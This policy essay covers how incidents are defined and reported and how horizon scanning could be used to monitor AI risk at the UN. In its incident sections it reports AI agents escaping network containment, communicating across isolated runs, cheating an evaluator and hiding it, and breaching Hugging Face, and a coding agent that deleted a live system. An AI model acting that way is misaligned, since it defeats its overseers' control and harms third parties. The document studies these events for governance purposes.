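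The OECD's 2024 definition of an AI incident is the most widely used. It defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an AI hazard. In February 2025 the OECD added a common reporting framework of 29 criteria, so that authorities in different countries could describe an incident in the same terms.

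The OECD also runs a public monitor that classifies events from news articles. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) classifies this as an incident rather than a hazard because it had actually harmed property. If OpenAI had stopped the agents at the edge of its own network, the same behaviour would probably have been classified as a hazard. It would also have been much less likely to appear in the news, and therefore in the monitor.

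Participants in the Royal Society workshop asked whether near misses should count. Reports of near misses are often the most valuable for prevention, because they reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt. They are also the easiest for a company to keep quiet about. According to the workshop summary, aviation companies have reasons to reduce risks, including avoiding fines. But AI developers can enter the market without having to share this kind of information.

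Harms that AI only amplifies are harder to classify. Criminals sent fraudulent emails long before language models could write them, and people spread false rumours without any software. The words "directly or indirectly" in the OECD definition could cover many such cases. A count using that definition would rise simply because more people, including criminals, use AI. One solution would be to record how much AI contributed to each case, from incidental use to harm that could not have happened without it, and to publish the categories separately.

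Existing regulators already cover some accidents involving AI. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, transport investigators will examine the crash, and a separate AI authority might duplicate their work or count the same accident twice. The Royal Society summary suggests that strengthening existing regulators in fields such as health may do more good than creating a separate system for AI. This approach would suit cars and medical devices better than a general-purpose agent, which may do tasks as different as writing software and booking flights.

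The workshop also found the purpose of reporting to the UN unclear. A company or government that reports an accident takes a legal and commercial risk, and it will want to know what it gets in return. Anonymous reporting would reduce the risk, and those who report would benefit from early warnings about other companies' accidents. In 2024 the Advisory Body had not yet explained what the UN would do with the reports.

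Even good incident counts need to be compared with how much AI is in use. If reports double while the number of AI agents in use grows tenfold, each agent may have become safer. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team found that agents in one of its hacking tests had carried out potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident and reported that it had run the test 122 times. If it also reported how many runs were affected, others could calculate a rate and see whether it falls in later tests.

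### Who supplies the data, and who has to

Companies hold most of the relevant data, including test results, records of what their agents did and complaints from customers. For years they largely decided for themselves what to publish, but the European Union and California now require them to report certain incidents.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice gives the companies that sign it two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. The code also asks companies for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on what that means, so two companies can comply and still produce assessments that can't be compared.

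In the United States, state laws set the reporting duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting.

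The Californian definition is narrower than the OECD's. It counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test of such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injures nobody, like the one at Hugging Face, could probably count only under that clause. The same event could therefore be an incident in the OECD's monitor, a reportable breach in Europe and a borderline case in California.

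None of these laws provides for sending reports to the UN. California exempts the reports from its public records law, though from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary without company names. The Panel could use such summaries, but it would see patterns in the reports only after a delay and without the details that explain them.

National AI safety institutes are a second source. They can examine a model before release and repeat a test on the next one, which outsiders usually cannot do. But few countries have an institute, and those that exist depend on developers for early access and choose tests to suit their own government's concerns. For instance, AISI's strength in cybersecurity is of little help to a country mainly worried about how AI affects its schools.

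Some data for monitoring AI risks can be collected without anyone's permission. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists about using public sources to detect AI systems that have escaped human control. They describe the Loss of Control Observatory, which collects conversations with AI systems that users have posted online and has documented hundreds of worrying cases. Such a collection costs little money and is independent of the companies, but it leaves out whatever users fail to notice or choose not to share. Bollinger and colleagues accept that much of the most telling evidence is in private company records.

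### Shared alerts in the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The governments and companies that signed it promise to work on information sharing, incident reporting and early warning. They describe rapid alert systems as essential to prevent harm from spreading. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository for them, which would make it easier to compare tests across countries.

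The wording on alerts is weaker than the summary suggests. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), as published on Government.nl, the signatories "recognize the value" of aligning their classifications of incidents and sharing timely information about serious ones. They will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what it might cover. The declaration sets no deadline, does not define a serious incident and includes no penalty for failing to share information. The passage on alerts mentions exchanges between companies and governments, among governments and among companies, but gives the UN no role.

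Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies among the signatories, while the Dutch government lists nine of each. The text remains open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have signed, but Stanciuc did not list the United States, China, Google or Meta as signatories. An alert system without them could miss an accident at several of the largest developers and would have no channel to the two governments with the most influence over the industry.

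### How the UN and governments could divide the work

Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the UN University led research for the Advisory Body. Her Global Observatory article sorts the UN's existing ways of monitoring risk by who collects the data, who analyses them, and whether the result covers the world or single countries. The table lists the four arrangements, with a judgement on how each would work for AI.

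| Arrangement | Existing example | Comparability | Local fit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The UN collects data and assesses global risk | UN disaster risk assessment | High | Low | Moderate, paid by the UN |
| The UN collects data and assesses each country | Food insecurity classification | High | Fairly good | High, paid by the UN |
| Governments assess themselves and report to the UN | Monitoring of epidemic risks | Uneven | Good | Low for the UN, higher for governments |
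| The UN gathers data and governments analyse them | World Bank climate data portal | High for data, low for conclusions | Good where a country has analysts | Fairly low for the UN |

Fournier-Tombs expected the Panel to begin with a global assessment, and its first report took that form. She gives the IPCC as another example of global assessment, though it does not collect its own data. Global assessment suits risks that come from the models themselves, because the same model is sold in many countries and one good test is useful to all of them. It works less well for harms that depend on local conditions. A chatbot that gives sound medical advice in English may give dangerous advice in a language with little training data, and a global average would not show the difference.

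If the UN assessed each country itself, it could use one method everywhere and help governments that lack specialists. But it would need staff or partners in almost 200 countries and the cooperation of many national agencies. Fournier-Tombs suggests that an existing observatory, such as those of the OECD or UNESCO, could do this work and publish the data for the Panel to use. The UN would then not have to build a new organisation, but the observatory would need more money and a wider mandate.

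Self-assessment by governments costs the UN least and makes the most of local knowledge, but its quality varies. A country that reports no AI incidents may have had none, or it may have nobody looking for them. Governments may also be reluctant to disclose failures in their own public services. The World Health Organization and the IAEA use national reports despite these problems, which a fixed form with a few compulsory questions would reduce.

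A shared data hub lets each government draw its own conclusions. This allows for differences between countries, some of which may accept more risk in return for faster growth. But the data help only governments that have people to analyse them, and two ministries could interpret the same figures in opposite ways.

Fournier-Tombs also remarks that there is little AI risk where there is little AI adoption. That is true of mistakes by a country's own AI systems, but not of attacks and fraud from abroad. A bank in a country with almost no AI industry can still lose money to criminals who use a foreign model.

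The arrangements can work together. A reasonable division would have national institutes run the capability tests they can already do, governments report harms on a common form, and a UN-linked observatory combine the test results with the harm reports. The form should stay largely the same from year to year because, as Fournier-Tombs notes, governments can judge whether their policies work only if this year's figures are comparable with last year's.

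### The Hugging Face incident and the Panel's first brief

Events in the summer of 2026 tested what the UN can do when something goes wrong. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got past restrictions on their network access and communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps.

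The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to the OECD monitor, and OpenAI did not notice it for days. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had found and contained an AI agent in its systems. Scientific American reported that the intruder had reached several credentials and some internal datasets, and that Hugging Face had found no changes to its public models.

Three outside researchers then spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Two came from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They wrote that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The UN had no means of requiring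 OpenAI to let them in.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September, 67 days after Hugging Face's disclosure and 26 days after the outside investigation. According to its summary, the brief drew on the two companies' disclosures, that investigation and wider research. In keeping with its mandate, the Panel did not investigate the incident itself.

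In the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses "loss of control" for cases where people cannot reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, named three conditions for this: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said that all three had occurred together in a real system that summer. The Panel regards neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. It is more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

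The Panel declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It added that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. It made no recommendations, but described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might consider.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the Panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a puzzle about machine behaviour. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, because the company had given them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few rules. In their view, the company's liability is reason enough to act, without appealing to disputed catastrophes. They also ask why the Panel chose this incident over the others it could have examined.

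The Panel named poor security as the immediate lesson, so criticizing its emphasis is more justified than accusing it of ignoring the company's part. The question of how it selects incidents is harder to answer. A striking case can show that something is possible, but not whether it is becoming more common. To judge that, the Panel would need to set a rule for choosing which incidents to examine and to ask the same questions about each.

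The indicators worth tracking also depend on the explanation. If misaligned goals are the main problem, a monitor should count how often agents break explicit instructions in comparable tests. If companies are careless, it should record how long they take to notice and stop an agent that leaves its test environment. OpenAI took days to notice. AISI contained the activity in its own July incident about an hour after discovering it, but that figure doesn't include the time before discovery. Both indicators are worth collecting, even before the dispute is settled.

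The brief was therefore a quick assessment made after the incident. The Panel had no earlier figures to compare with the incident and no threshold that required it to respond. OpenAI held the data that might have given a warning, since the agents' misconduct had begun there weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI might have prevented the attack by counting the runs in which agents got past network restrictions and stopping the tests once the count reached a set level. A UN body could have helped only if it had received that count in June.

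The brief still reached governments at a useful moment, two days before Bengio attended a UN Security Council meeting on AI. Unlike the General Assembly, the Council can make decisions that bind member states. The Panel could make its next brief on AI agents more like monitoring by asking OpenAI, AISI and other organisations for the same few figures each time.

### Proposals for a standing monitoring body

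The Panel observes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. Others have concluded that a permanent body should collect incident reports. In June 2026, a few weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, Bollinger and colleagues made a detailed proposal for an international monitoring capability that would be independent of AI developers and of any single country's jurisdiction. It would be federated, with several centres sharing the work.

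The argument for a monitoring body is that most safety work takes place before release, while many failures appear only when busy staff use a system alongside their organisation's old software. In one cited case from December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine repair job, decided to delete and rebuild a live system, and caused a 13-hour outage. No institution is responsible for connecting such cases across companies and borders. The proposed body would work from public sources at first and rely on national AI safety institutes for access to confidential data.

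Bollinger and colleagues think philanthropic money could pay for a start now, without waiting for a treaty. That is the proposal's main attraction. However, while a charity can collect what people publish, it cannot compel a company to hand over its records, and a government may ignore its warnings. Bollinger and colleagues call their methods exploratory and wrote that there had been no confirmed real-world loss of control to test them on.

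In July, the Paris Peace Forum (2026), which brings together governments, companies and civil society, proposed a narrower initiative to fill gaps in the shared evidence on how attackers misuse AI in cyberspace. The proposal builds on consultations the Forum had held since 2024. The narrow subject makes it easier to agree on definitions, and security companies already have experience exchanging information about attacks. However, the initiative would not help with most of the other risks on the Panel's list.

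The Royal Society workshop favoured a more modest role for the UN, as a hub that passes knowledge to the international and national bodies responsible for responding. A hub would need fewer staff than a full monitoring agency and would compete less with existing regulators. It would still need a steady supply of reports. The EU and California already collect some, so the easiest first step would be an agreement to share summaries of them in the OECD's format. The Panel could then assess the summaries, but the General Assembly or another UN body would first have to assign someone to collect them.

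## Horizon scanning

Horizon scanning is a way to look for kinds of incident that nobody has described yet, which a hub for incident reports cannot count. Conservationists and health agencies have done this long enough to check some of their results, and the UN tried a simple version for AI in May 2024.

### How a scan works

William Sutherland of the University of Cambridge has led a yearly scan for conservation since 2009. The seventeenth scan, which Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, describe in enough detail for others to copy, went as follows:

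1. Gather signs. Each of 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers submitted between two and five issues. Together they had consulted about 700 people, and they came up with 96 issues.
2. Clean the list. The organisers dropped six issues that fell outside the scope of the scan and merged two pairs of duplicates, which left 88.
3. Score. Each participant privately gave every issue a score from 1 to 1,000, based on its novelty and its potential impact over the next five to ten years. The organisers converted the scores to ranks.
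4. Investigate. The organisers cut the list to 35, mainly by rank. They also removed issues that more than 55% of participants had heard of, unless someone made a good case for keeping one. Each participant then looked into four or five issues that other people had submitted.
5. Discuss and score again. The group held a workshop in September 2025, debated each issue and scored it a second time.
6. Publish. The 15 issues with the best median rank went into a journal article.
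7. Look back. Each year the team also examines what became of issues from the scan ten years earlier.

Using ranks stops a participant who gives everything high marks from having more influence than a stricter one. People get tired and careless towards the end of a list of 88 issues, so the organisers used three different orders.

The two rounds of private scoring are a version of the Delphi method, a technique for combining expert judgements. The experts first answer alone and anonymously, then learn how the others answered and why, and answer again. Anonymity makes it easier for them to change their minds and reduces the influence of famous colleagues. In an earlier scan, the organisers also ensured that whoever suggested an issue was not among the first three people to discuss it, as Sutherland, Aveling and colleagues report in *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* (2014).

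Many scanning programmes also rank issues by likelihood, according to *Enhancing the value of horizon scanning through collaborative review*. For AI, it would be sensible to score novelty, likelihood and impact separately, because a single combined score can hide an issue that has only a 2% chance of happening but would be catastrophic.

A scan also works better when people describe precisely what they have noticed. *Conservation issues on the horizon* (The Applied Ecologist's Blog, 2019) looks back on ten years of conservation scans and reports that the most successful issues were often specific ones, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic. Vague issues are usually familiar already and hard to act on. In a scan for AI risks, "agents from two companies have started to exchange passwords" would be a better entry than "agents threaten security". The organisers of the conservation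 scans also struggled to find people who understood a wide range of new technologies, and a scan for AI risks would have the same difficulty.

### Forecasts and scenarios

People often confuse scanning with forecasting and scenario writing. A forecaster gives the probability that a specific event will happen by a set date, such as a 15% chance that police in ten countries will report a certain kind of fraud before January 2028. A scenario writer describes several possible futures in some detail, without having to say which is most likely, so that an organisation can test its plans against each.

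A horizon scanner works at an earlier stage than a forecaster or scenario writer, before anyone has thought of the question. Suppose a scanner notices that three small firms now sell AI agents that can open bank accounts. That finding could prompt a forecaster to estimate how many banks will have blocked such agents within two years, and a scenario writer to describe a country where most new accounts belong to software.

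The three kinds of work also differ in how easily others can check them. Anyone can score a forecast once its date has passed. Scenarios can be useful even if none of them comes true, so there is little to score. Others can check a scan only if somebody goes back after several years and decides which issues turned out to matter.

### The Pulse Check of May 2024

While preparing its final report, the UN AI Advisory Body asked the office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology to survey experts about the risks of AI. The office ran the survey, called the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, from 13 to 25 May 2024 as part of what the report's annex describes as a horizon-scanning exercise. It invited people from its own networks and the Advisory Body's, and kept adding experts from regions often left out of discussions of AI.

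The 348 respondents came from 68 countries. Half were nationals of countries in the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States, Canada and Australia. Seventy-two respondents (21%) were from the United States. Just over a third of all respondents (127) said they had technical expertise in training or developing AI.

Most of the questions were about the following 18 months. Of the respondents, 74% expected technical change in AI to speed up compared with the previous three months, and 89% expected adoption to do so. Most (71%) were concerned or very concerned that harm from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread. Half had become more concerned in the previous three months, and almost none had become less concerned.

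The office also asked respondents to rate their concern about each area in a list of 14 areas of harm, from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned). The table shows the average ratings for the top four and bottom four areas on the list.

| Area of harm | Western group | All other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the integrity of information | 4.28 | 4.13 |
| Use of AI by states in armed conflict | 4.03 | 4.20 |
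| Inequality from unequal control of AI | 4.06 | 4.14 |
| Malicious use by non-State actors | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Environmental harm | 3.51 | 3.57 |
| Harm to workers from the adoption of AI | 3.36 | 3.54 |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | 2.95 | 3.28 |
| Unintended interactions among several AI systems | 3.04 | 2.98 |

The survey is good evidence of what a broad group of informed people worried about in the spring of 2024, and of where groups disagreed. Women, for example, were more concerned than men in all 14 areas, and people from outside the Western group worried more about inaccurate information from AI in critical fields. A committee drawn from one country or profession could easily have overlooked these differences.

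The ratings cannot show how likely a harm was, since a person might give a 4 to a harm that seems probable or to one that seems unlikely but terrible. The respondents were also not a random sample of experts, so adding more people from the same networks would not have made the averages more representative. They answered only once, without seeing one another's reasons, so the exercise lacked the second round of a Delphi study.

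A more basic weakness for horizon scanning was that the survey's 14 harms were listed in advance, so the list could only measure concern about risks its writers already knew. Any new risk had to come from the free-text questions.

Three months later the same office ran a companion survey on the possible benefits of AI, since horizon scanning covers opportunities as well as threats. It invited more than 1,000 people, and 121 replied. With a response rate of about 12%, enthusiasts could easily be over-represented, particularly as the questions covered only positive effects.

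### Which worries came true

The 18 months ended in November 2025. The forecast of faster change is the easiest to check. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam show that progress was rapid, but showing that the pace had increased, as the respondents expected, would also require a comparable measure for early 2024.

The concern ratings are harder to check, because nobody defined how much worse a harm had to become to count as "substantially more serious". For example, the misconduct of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 combined unintended autonomous actions with unintended interactions, the two harms at the bottom of the table, which had worried the experts least.

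The survey's choice of an 18-month period was more at fault than the respondents' ratings. The incident took place at least six months after that period ended, and the respondents may have been right that such events would remain minor until then. Some experts already expected companies to deploy AI agents in 2025, and a question about the following five years might have produced quite different ratings.

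The free-text answers did better than the fixed list in some respects. Respondents could name groups they feared AI would harm, and 188 gave a meaningful answer. They most often named the global South (46 mentions) and marginalised communities (43). But at least two people named "people who treat AI as a companion", and at least two named workers early in their careers. In 2026 the Panel reported harm from chatbots that agree with distressed users, and cited American research finding that the position of young workers in occupations exposed to AI had worsened.

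These look like the weak signs a scan is supposed to catch. They are also easy to pick out in hindsight from a chart of about 40 groups that includes teachers, small businesses and "everyone". In 2024 the office would have needed a second round, with experts looking into the rarer answers, to tell which deserved attention.

### Two kinds of error

An invented example shows why this sorting is difficult. Suppose scanners collect 200 candidate signs, of which 10 will turn out to matter. They flag 8 of those 10, along with 19 of the other 190. Only 8 of the 27 flagged signs, or about 30%, will matter, and the scanners have missed 2 others that will.

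The scanners were right about 30% of the signs they flagged, about six times the 5% that someone picking at random would achieve. They correctly set aside 90% of the unimportant signs, but these so outnumber the important ones that most of the flags were still wrong.

The scanners could demand a higher score before flagging a sign, or accept a lower one. The table adds invented results for both.

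| Cut-off | Signs flagged | Flagged signs that matter | Share of flags that are right | Important signs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 66 | 9 | 14% | 1 |
| Middle | 27 | 8 | 30% | 2 |
| Strict | 9 | 5 | 56% | 5 |

With the strict cut-off, most of the flags are right, but the scanners miss half of the important signs. Moving from the strict to the middle cut-off means following up 18 more signs to find 3 more important ones, or 6 for each. Moving from the middle to the loose cut-off means following up another 39 to find one more. That might still be worthwhile if each follow-up takes an analyst two days and the missed sign would have been the start of a pandemic. The strict cut-off may be enough for a risk whose harm governments could easily repair later.

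The table does not account for important developments that will be missing from the 200 signs because no participant had noticed them. No cut-off can recover these, and the only remedy is to ask more people and a wider range of people.

### The record of earlier scans

Few horizon scanners have published figures for both their false alarms and their misses. Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, did so for the National Horizon Scanning Centre, the main British early warning system for new health technologies. They treated each prediction like a medical test result and compared it with experts' views of the technology's impact three to five years later.

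The centre correctly identified 71% of the technologies that had an impact and correctly dismissed 73% of the rest. Yet only 14% of its predictions of impact were right, the same share as with the loose cut-off in the example and for the same reason. These percentages imply that only about 6% of the technologies had an impact. When the centre predicted no impact, it was right 98% of the time, but somebody who dismissed every technology would have been right about 94% of the time.

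The first figure is very uncertain because so few technologies had an impact. Simpson and colleagues give a range of 36% to 92%.

In Spain, a network of health agencies called RedETS scans for new technologies other than drugs. *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network identified 338 between 2016 and 2023. In a preliminary analysis of the main sources, 31% of the technologies received a full assessment, in every case three years after RedETS identified them. A full assessment shows that the health system took an interest in a technology, but not that the technology changed anything for patients. The scan may also have prompted some of the assessments.

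*Ten Years On* reviews all 15 conservation issues from Sutherland's first scan, in 2009. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had gained widespread attention and had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects, and three had not emerged.

| Scan | What counted as success | Flagged items that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| British health technologies | Experts saw an impact after three to five years | 14% |
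| Spanish health technologies | The technology later had a full assessment | 31% |
| Conservation, 2009 | Widespread effects after ten years | 33% |
| Conservation, 2009 | At least moderate effects after ten years | 73% |

The percentages are weak evidence of which scanners are better, because each team used a different test. The conservation scan's issues had ten years to develop, and the scan's own organisers reviewed it. The 2009 result also more than doubles if moderate effects count, so anyone who quotes a scan's hit rate should explain what counted as a hit.

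The review of the 2009 scan covered only the issues that the scan had published, so it could not show how many important issues the scan had missed. Sutherland and colleagues had suggested in 2014 that success could also be measured by a fall in the share of emerging issues that nobody identified. A simple first step would be to keep the issues that the scorers rejected, more than 70 of the 88 in the latest scan, and review those after ten years too.

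Scans are also hard to score when a warning works, because the harm it warned of does not happen. In 2016 the conservation scan flagged unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. Sutherland and colleagues report in the 2026 scan that an international agreement, which took effect in 2021, has ruled this out for at least 16 years. A strict scorer would mark the issue as a false alarm, although nobody can tell whether the scan contributed to the agreement. Simpson and colleagues raise the same problem for health, where early warnings are partly meant to control how fast a technology spreads.

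For this reason some writers judge scans by other standards. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) concludes that scans are meant to improve preparedness rather than accuracy. Sutherland and colleagues thought a scan was arguably most valuable for prompting people to prevent a plausible threat. Their example was American food safety regulators, who learned partly from the 2012 scan that sterile farming could harm wildlife around the fields.

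This argument has some merit, but a scan is hard to improve if nobody can ever judge it wrong. Preparedness can also be measured. *Ten Years On* includes a survey of 12 conservation organisations, whose awareness of most of the 2009 issues had risen since the scan. Some of that increase would have happened without the scan, as microplastics became front-page news, so comparing organisations that had read the scan with others that had not would better show its effect.

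The 2016 conservation scan also listed artificial superintelligence, and Sutherland and colleagues now count AI among the issues that have developed rapidly. But they discuss only six of the 2016 issues, so their review does not provide a hit rate for the scan.

The UN Environment Programme's World Conservation Monitoring Centre contributed to the latest biological conservation scan and has an established role in the process, according to BES-Net's notice, *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*. Some people in the UN system therefore know from experience how to run a structured scan, though their field is biodiversity.

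### Doubts at the Royal Society workshop

When the Advisory Body first proposed that the UN should scan for AI risks, it gave few details. Participants in the Royal Society workshop of February 2024 wanted to know what the scan was for. The UN might use it to anticipate risks, prepare regulation or protect particular Sustainable Development Goals. It was also unclear whether the scan would cover how companies develop AI, who has access to it, how people use it or the effects of that use.

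These choices affect the rest of the design. A scan meant to help regulators next year needs a short time frame and specific issues. One meant to warn of slow social change needs a horizon of ten years or more, and repeating it every six months would mostly produce the same list. Scientists would want the evidence behind each sign, while a minister may read only half a page. The Pulse Check, three months after the workshop, set a time frame of 18 months but did not specify who should act on the answers.

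Participants also doubted that the UN had the resources to scan very often, since it would have to attract and keep engineers, social scientists and people skilled in public engagement. They expected people in some cultures to see a system as useful and people in others to see it as dangerous. They asked how the UN's work would differ from that of existing groups such as the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures.

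As an alternative, the workshop suggested that the UN combine the results of scans done by others. This would be cheaper and avoid competing with the OECD. It would also use the UN's wide membership, because a sign that looks trivial in one country's scan may also appear in several others.

*Enhancing the value of horizon scanning through collaborative review* describes a procedure that the UN could adapt. Each organisation ranks the issues from a scan by urgency and impact, then the organisations share and refine their rankings and publish the results. The UN could start with the issues from several national scans and ask governments and agencies to rank them all.

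Combining scans has drawbacks. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies*, a paper on scans for new health technologies, points out that there is no standard guidance for reporting how issues were found, selected and ranked. The UN could therefore find the same issue near the top of three lists and be unable to tell whether three teams had noticed it independently or had all read the same newspaper article. Combining scans also doesn't fill the gaps they share. If no poor country runs a scan, merging the existing ones will not reveal what people in those countries have begun to notice.

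The UN could fill that gap by also collecting a modest number of signs of new risks from countries that don't run their own scans. Its country offices and agencies would be natural sources.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI can now help with the forecasting part of this work. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their lead was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

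Humans do a little better in the individual results, where four of the ten professionals beat every bot. The bots also vary greatly in quality. A team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points, so an organisation using such systems would have to choose them by their track record.

A second comparison supports the same conclusion. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that it could not statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. ForecastBench is a test that compares the two. The institute warned that it had last collected human forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

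Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) objects that forecasters receive the current market price along with the question. By August, ForecastBench had tested 527 human and AI forecasters. Of those with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none clearly beat it. A system could therefore score well on these questions by copying the market price.

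This objection matters a good deal for new risks, because nobody bets on a danger that only a few people have noticed, so there is no market price for a system to copy. The institute's other questions are not much closer to the task of judging new risks, since they draw on long series of economic and similar data. A good score on either kind of question is encouraging, but it does not show that a system can judge a warning sign that has no past data behind it.

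Forecasting systems would be most useful after the first round of a scan. The organisers could turn each of the 27 flagged signs in the example into two or three dated questions, such as whether a second company will report the same fault within six months. A bot could answer them all in an afternoon and update its answers every week, which no panel of volunteers would do. As the dates passed, the organisers would also build a record of who had been right, years before a ten-year review.

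Computers have long helped find signs of new risks by searching more text than people can read. An Australian system that searches news and social media for animal and plant diseases once picked up a report of a herpes virus at a British oyster farm. The farm had bought used equipment from a French farm with the disease. Australia then began to decontaminate all used aquaculture equipment on arrival. People still had to decide that this report, out of many, was important.

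Language models can cover far more sources than that system could, but they may also propose issues that only sound new. In the latest conservation scan, the organisers found that participants had prepared two of the issues with generative AI. They gave both extra scrutiny, and neither reached the final 15. Two cases are too few to show how well AI can spot new issues.

Some of the systems that match superforecasters on ForecastBench are entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, which both develop advanced AI. The UN would be unwise to rely on a developer's own model to estimate the chance of an accident at that company. Using systems from several companies, and comparing their forecasts with those of humans on the same questions, would reduce the problem.

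### Who scans for the UN

The UN AI Advisory Body recommended that the future scientific panel do part of this work by publishing, in addition to a yearly report, ad hoc reports on emerging issues, "in particular the emergence of new risks". The General Assembly allowed the Panel to write thematic briefs, which could serve that purpose, but did not name horizon scanning in the Panel's mandate.

So far the Panel has not used the briefs in this way. Its first brief covered an incident that had been public for more than two months. The list of open questions in its July report is not a scan either, because it covers subjects already well known in the field, such as employment and energy use.

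The Pulse Check could have been the start of a regular exercise, but the Advisory Body finished its work four months later. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, whose head was then the Envoy on Technology, would be an obvious place to repeat it. Individual agencies may well watch for new uses of AI in their own fields. But the General Assembly has not asked the Panel to scan regularly across all fields, and it is not clear that any other UN office does so.

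The Panel could probably begin without a new resolution. If each of its 40 members submitted five signs, it would have 200 candidates, and the conservation scan shows that a group of 26 can complete the scoring with private online rounds and one workshop. The main obstacle is the wording of the Panel's mandate, which limits it to "evidence-based" assessment of existing research. A government that disliked a warning could object that the evidence behind it, such as three police reports, does not count as research.

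The Panel could meet that objection by publishing the short list separately from its findings and stating plainly that most of the signs will come to nothing. It could also archive the signs it rejected, so a later panel can count what this one missed.

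## Which disciplines and regions take part

The membership of an expert group affects what it overlooks. The General Assembly wanted the Panel to cover many fields and every region. According to the official list of members, the Panel came closer to this goal on regions than on fields.

### Two kinds of work across fields

In multidisciplinary work, people from several fields each study a subject with their own methods and publish the results together. In interdisciplinary work, they combine their methods in a single analysis. A group with members from different fields may do neither, for instance if a lawyer, a doctor and an engineer only summarise the same computer science papers.

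A multidisciplinary report on chatbots that try to change people's minds might have one chapter by engineers on how the models are trained and another by political scientists on how voters form opinions. An interdisciplinary study would alter the training and measure how much people's opinions change. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites research of this second kind, in which extra training after the main stage made models up to 51% more persuasive and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive.

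The UN General Assembly's resolution set up a "multidisciplinary" Panel and asked the Secretary-General to pick members with "an interdisciplinary perspective", but it defined neither term. The most natural reading is that the Panel as a whole should cover many fields and each member should be able to work outside their own. Anyone can count the fields represented, but only the members' writing shows whether they can work outside their own.

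### Reasons for a wide membership

Canales and colleagues wanted experts to study AI systems in combination with the people and institutions that use them, because much of the harm depends on how the systems are used. The same face recognition software can unlock a phone or pick out protesters in a crowd. A computer scientist can measure its error rate in both cases, but can't tell from that whether people stop going to protests.

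Their next reason was that the countries that control a technology are often not the ones that live with its effects. They saw a similar tension in the IPCC between research on climate physics and research on how the worst-hit countries can adapt. They also distinguished harms that investigators can trace to one system, such as a biased loan decision, from collective harms such as the erosion of democracy, which may have no single source. An audit of one product can reveal the first kind, but studying collective harms takes people who know how societies change over years.

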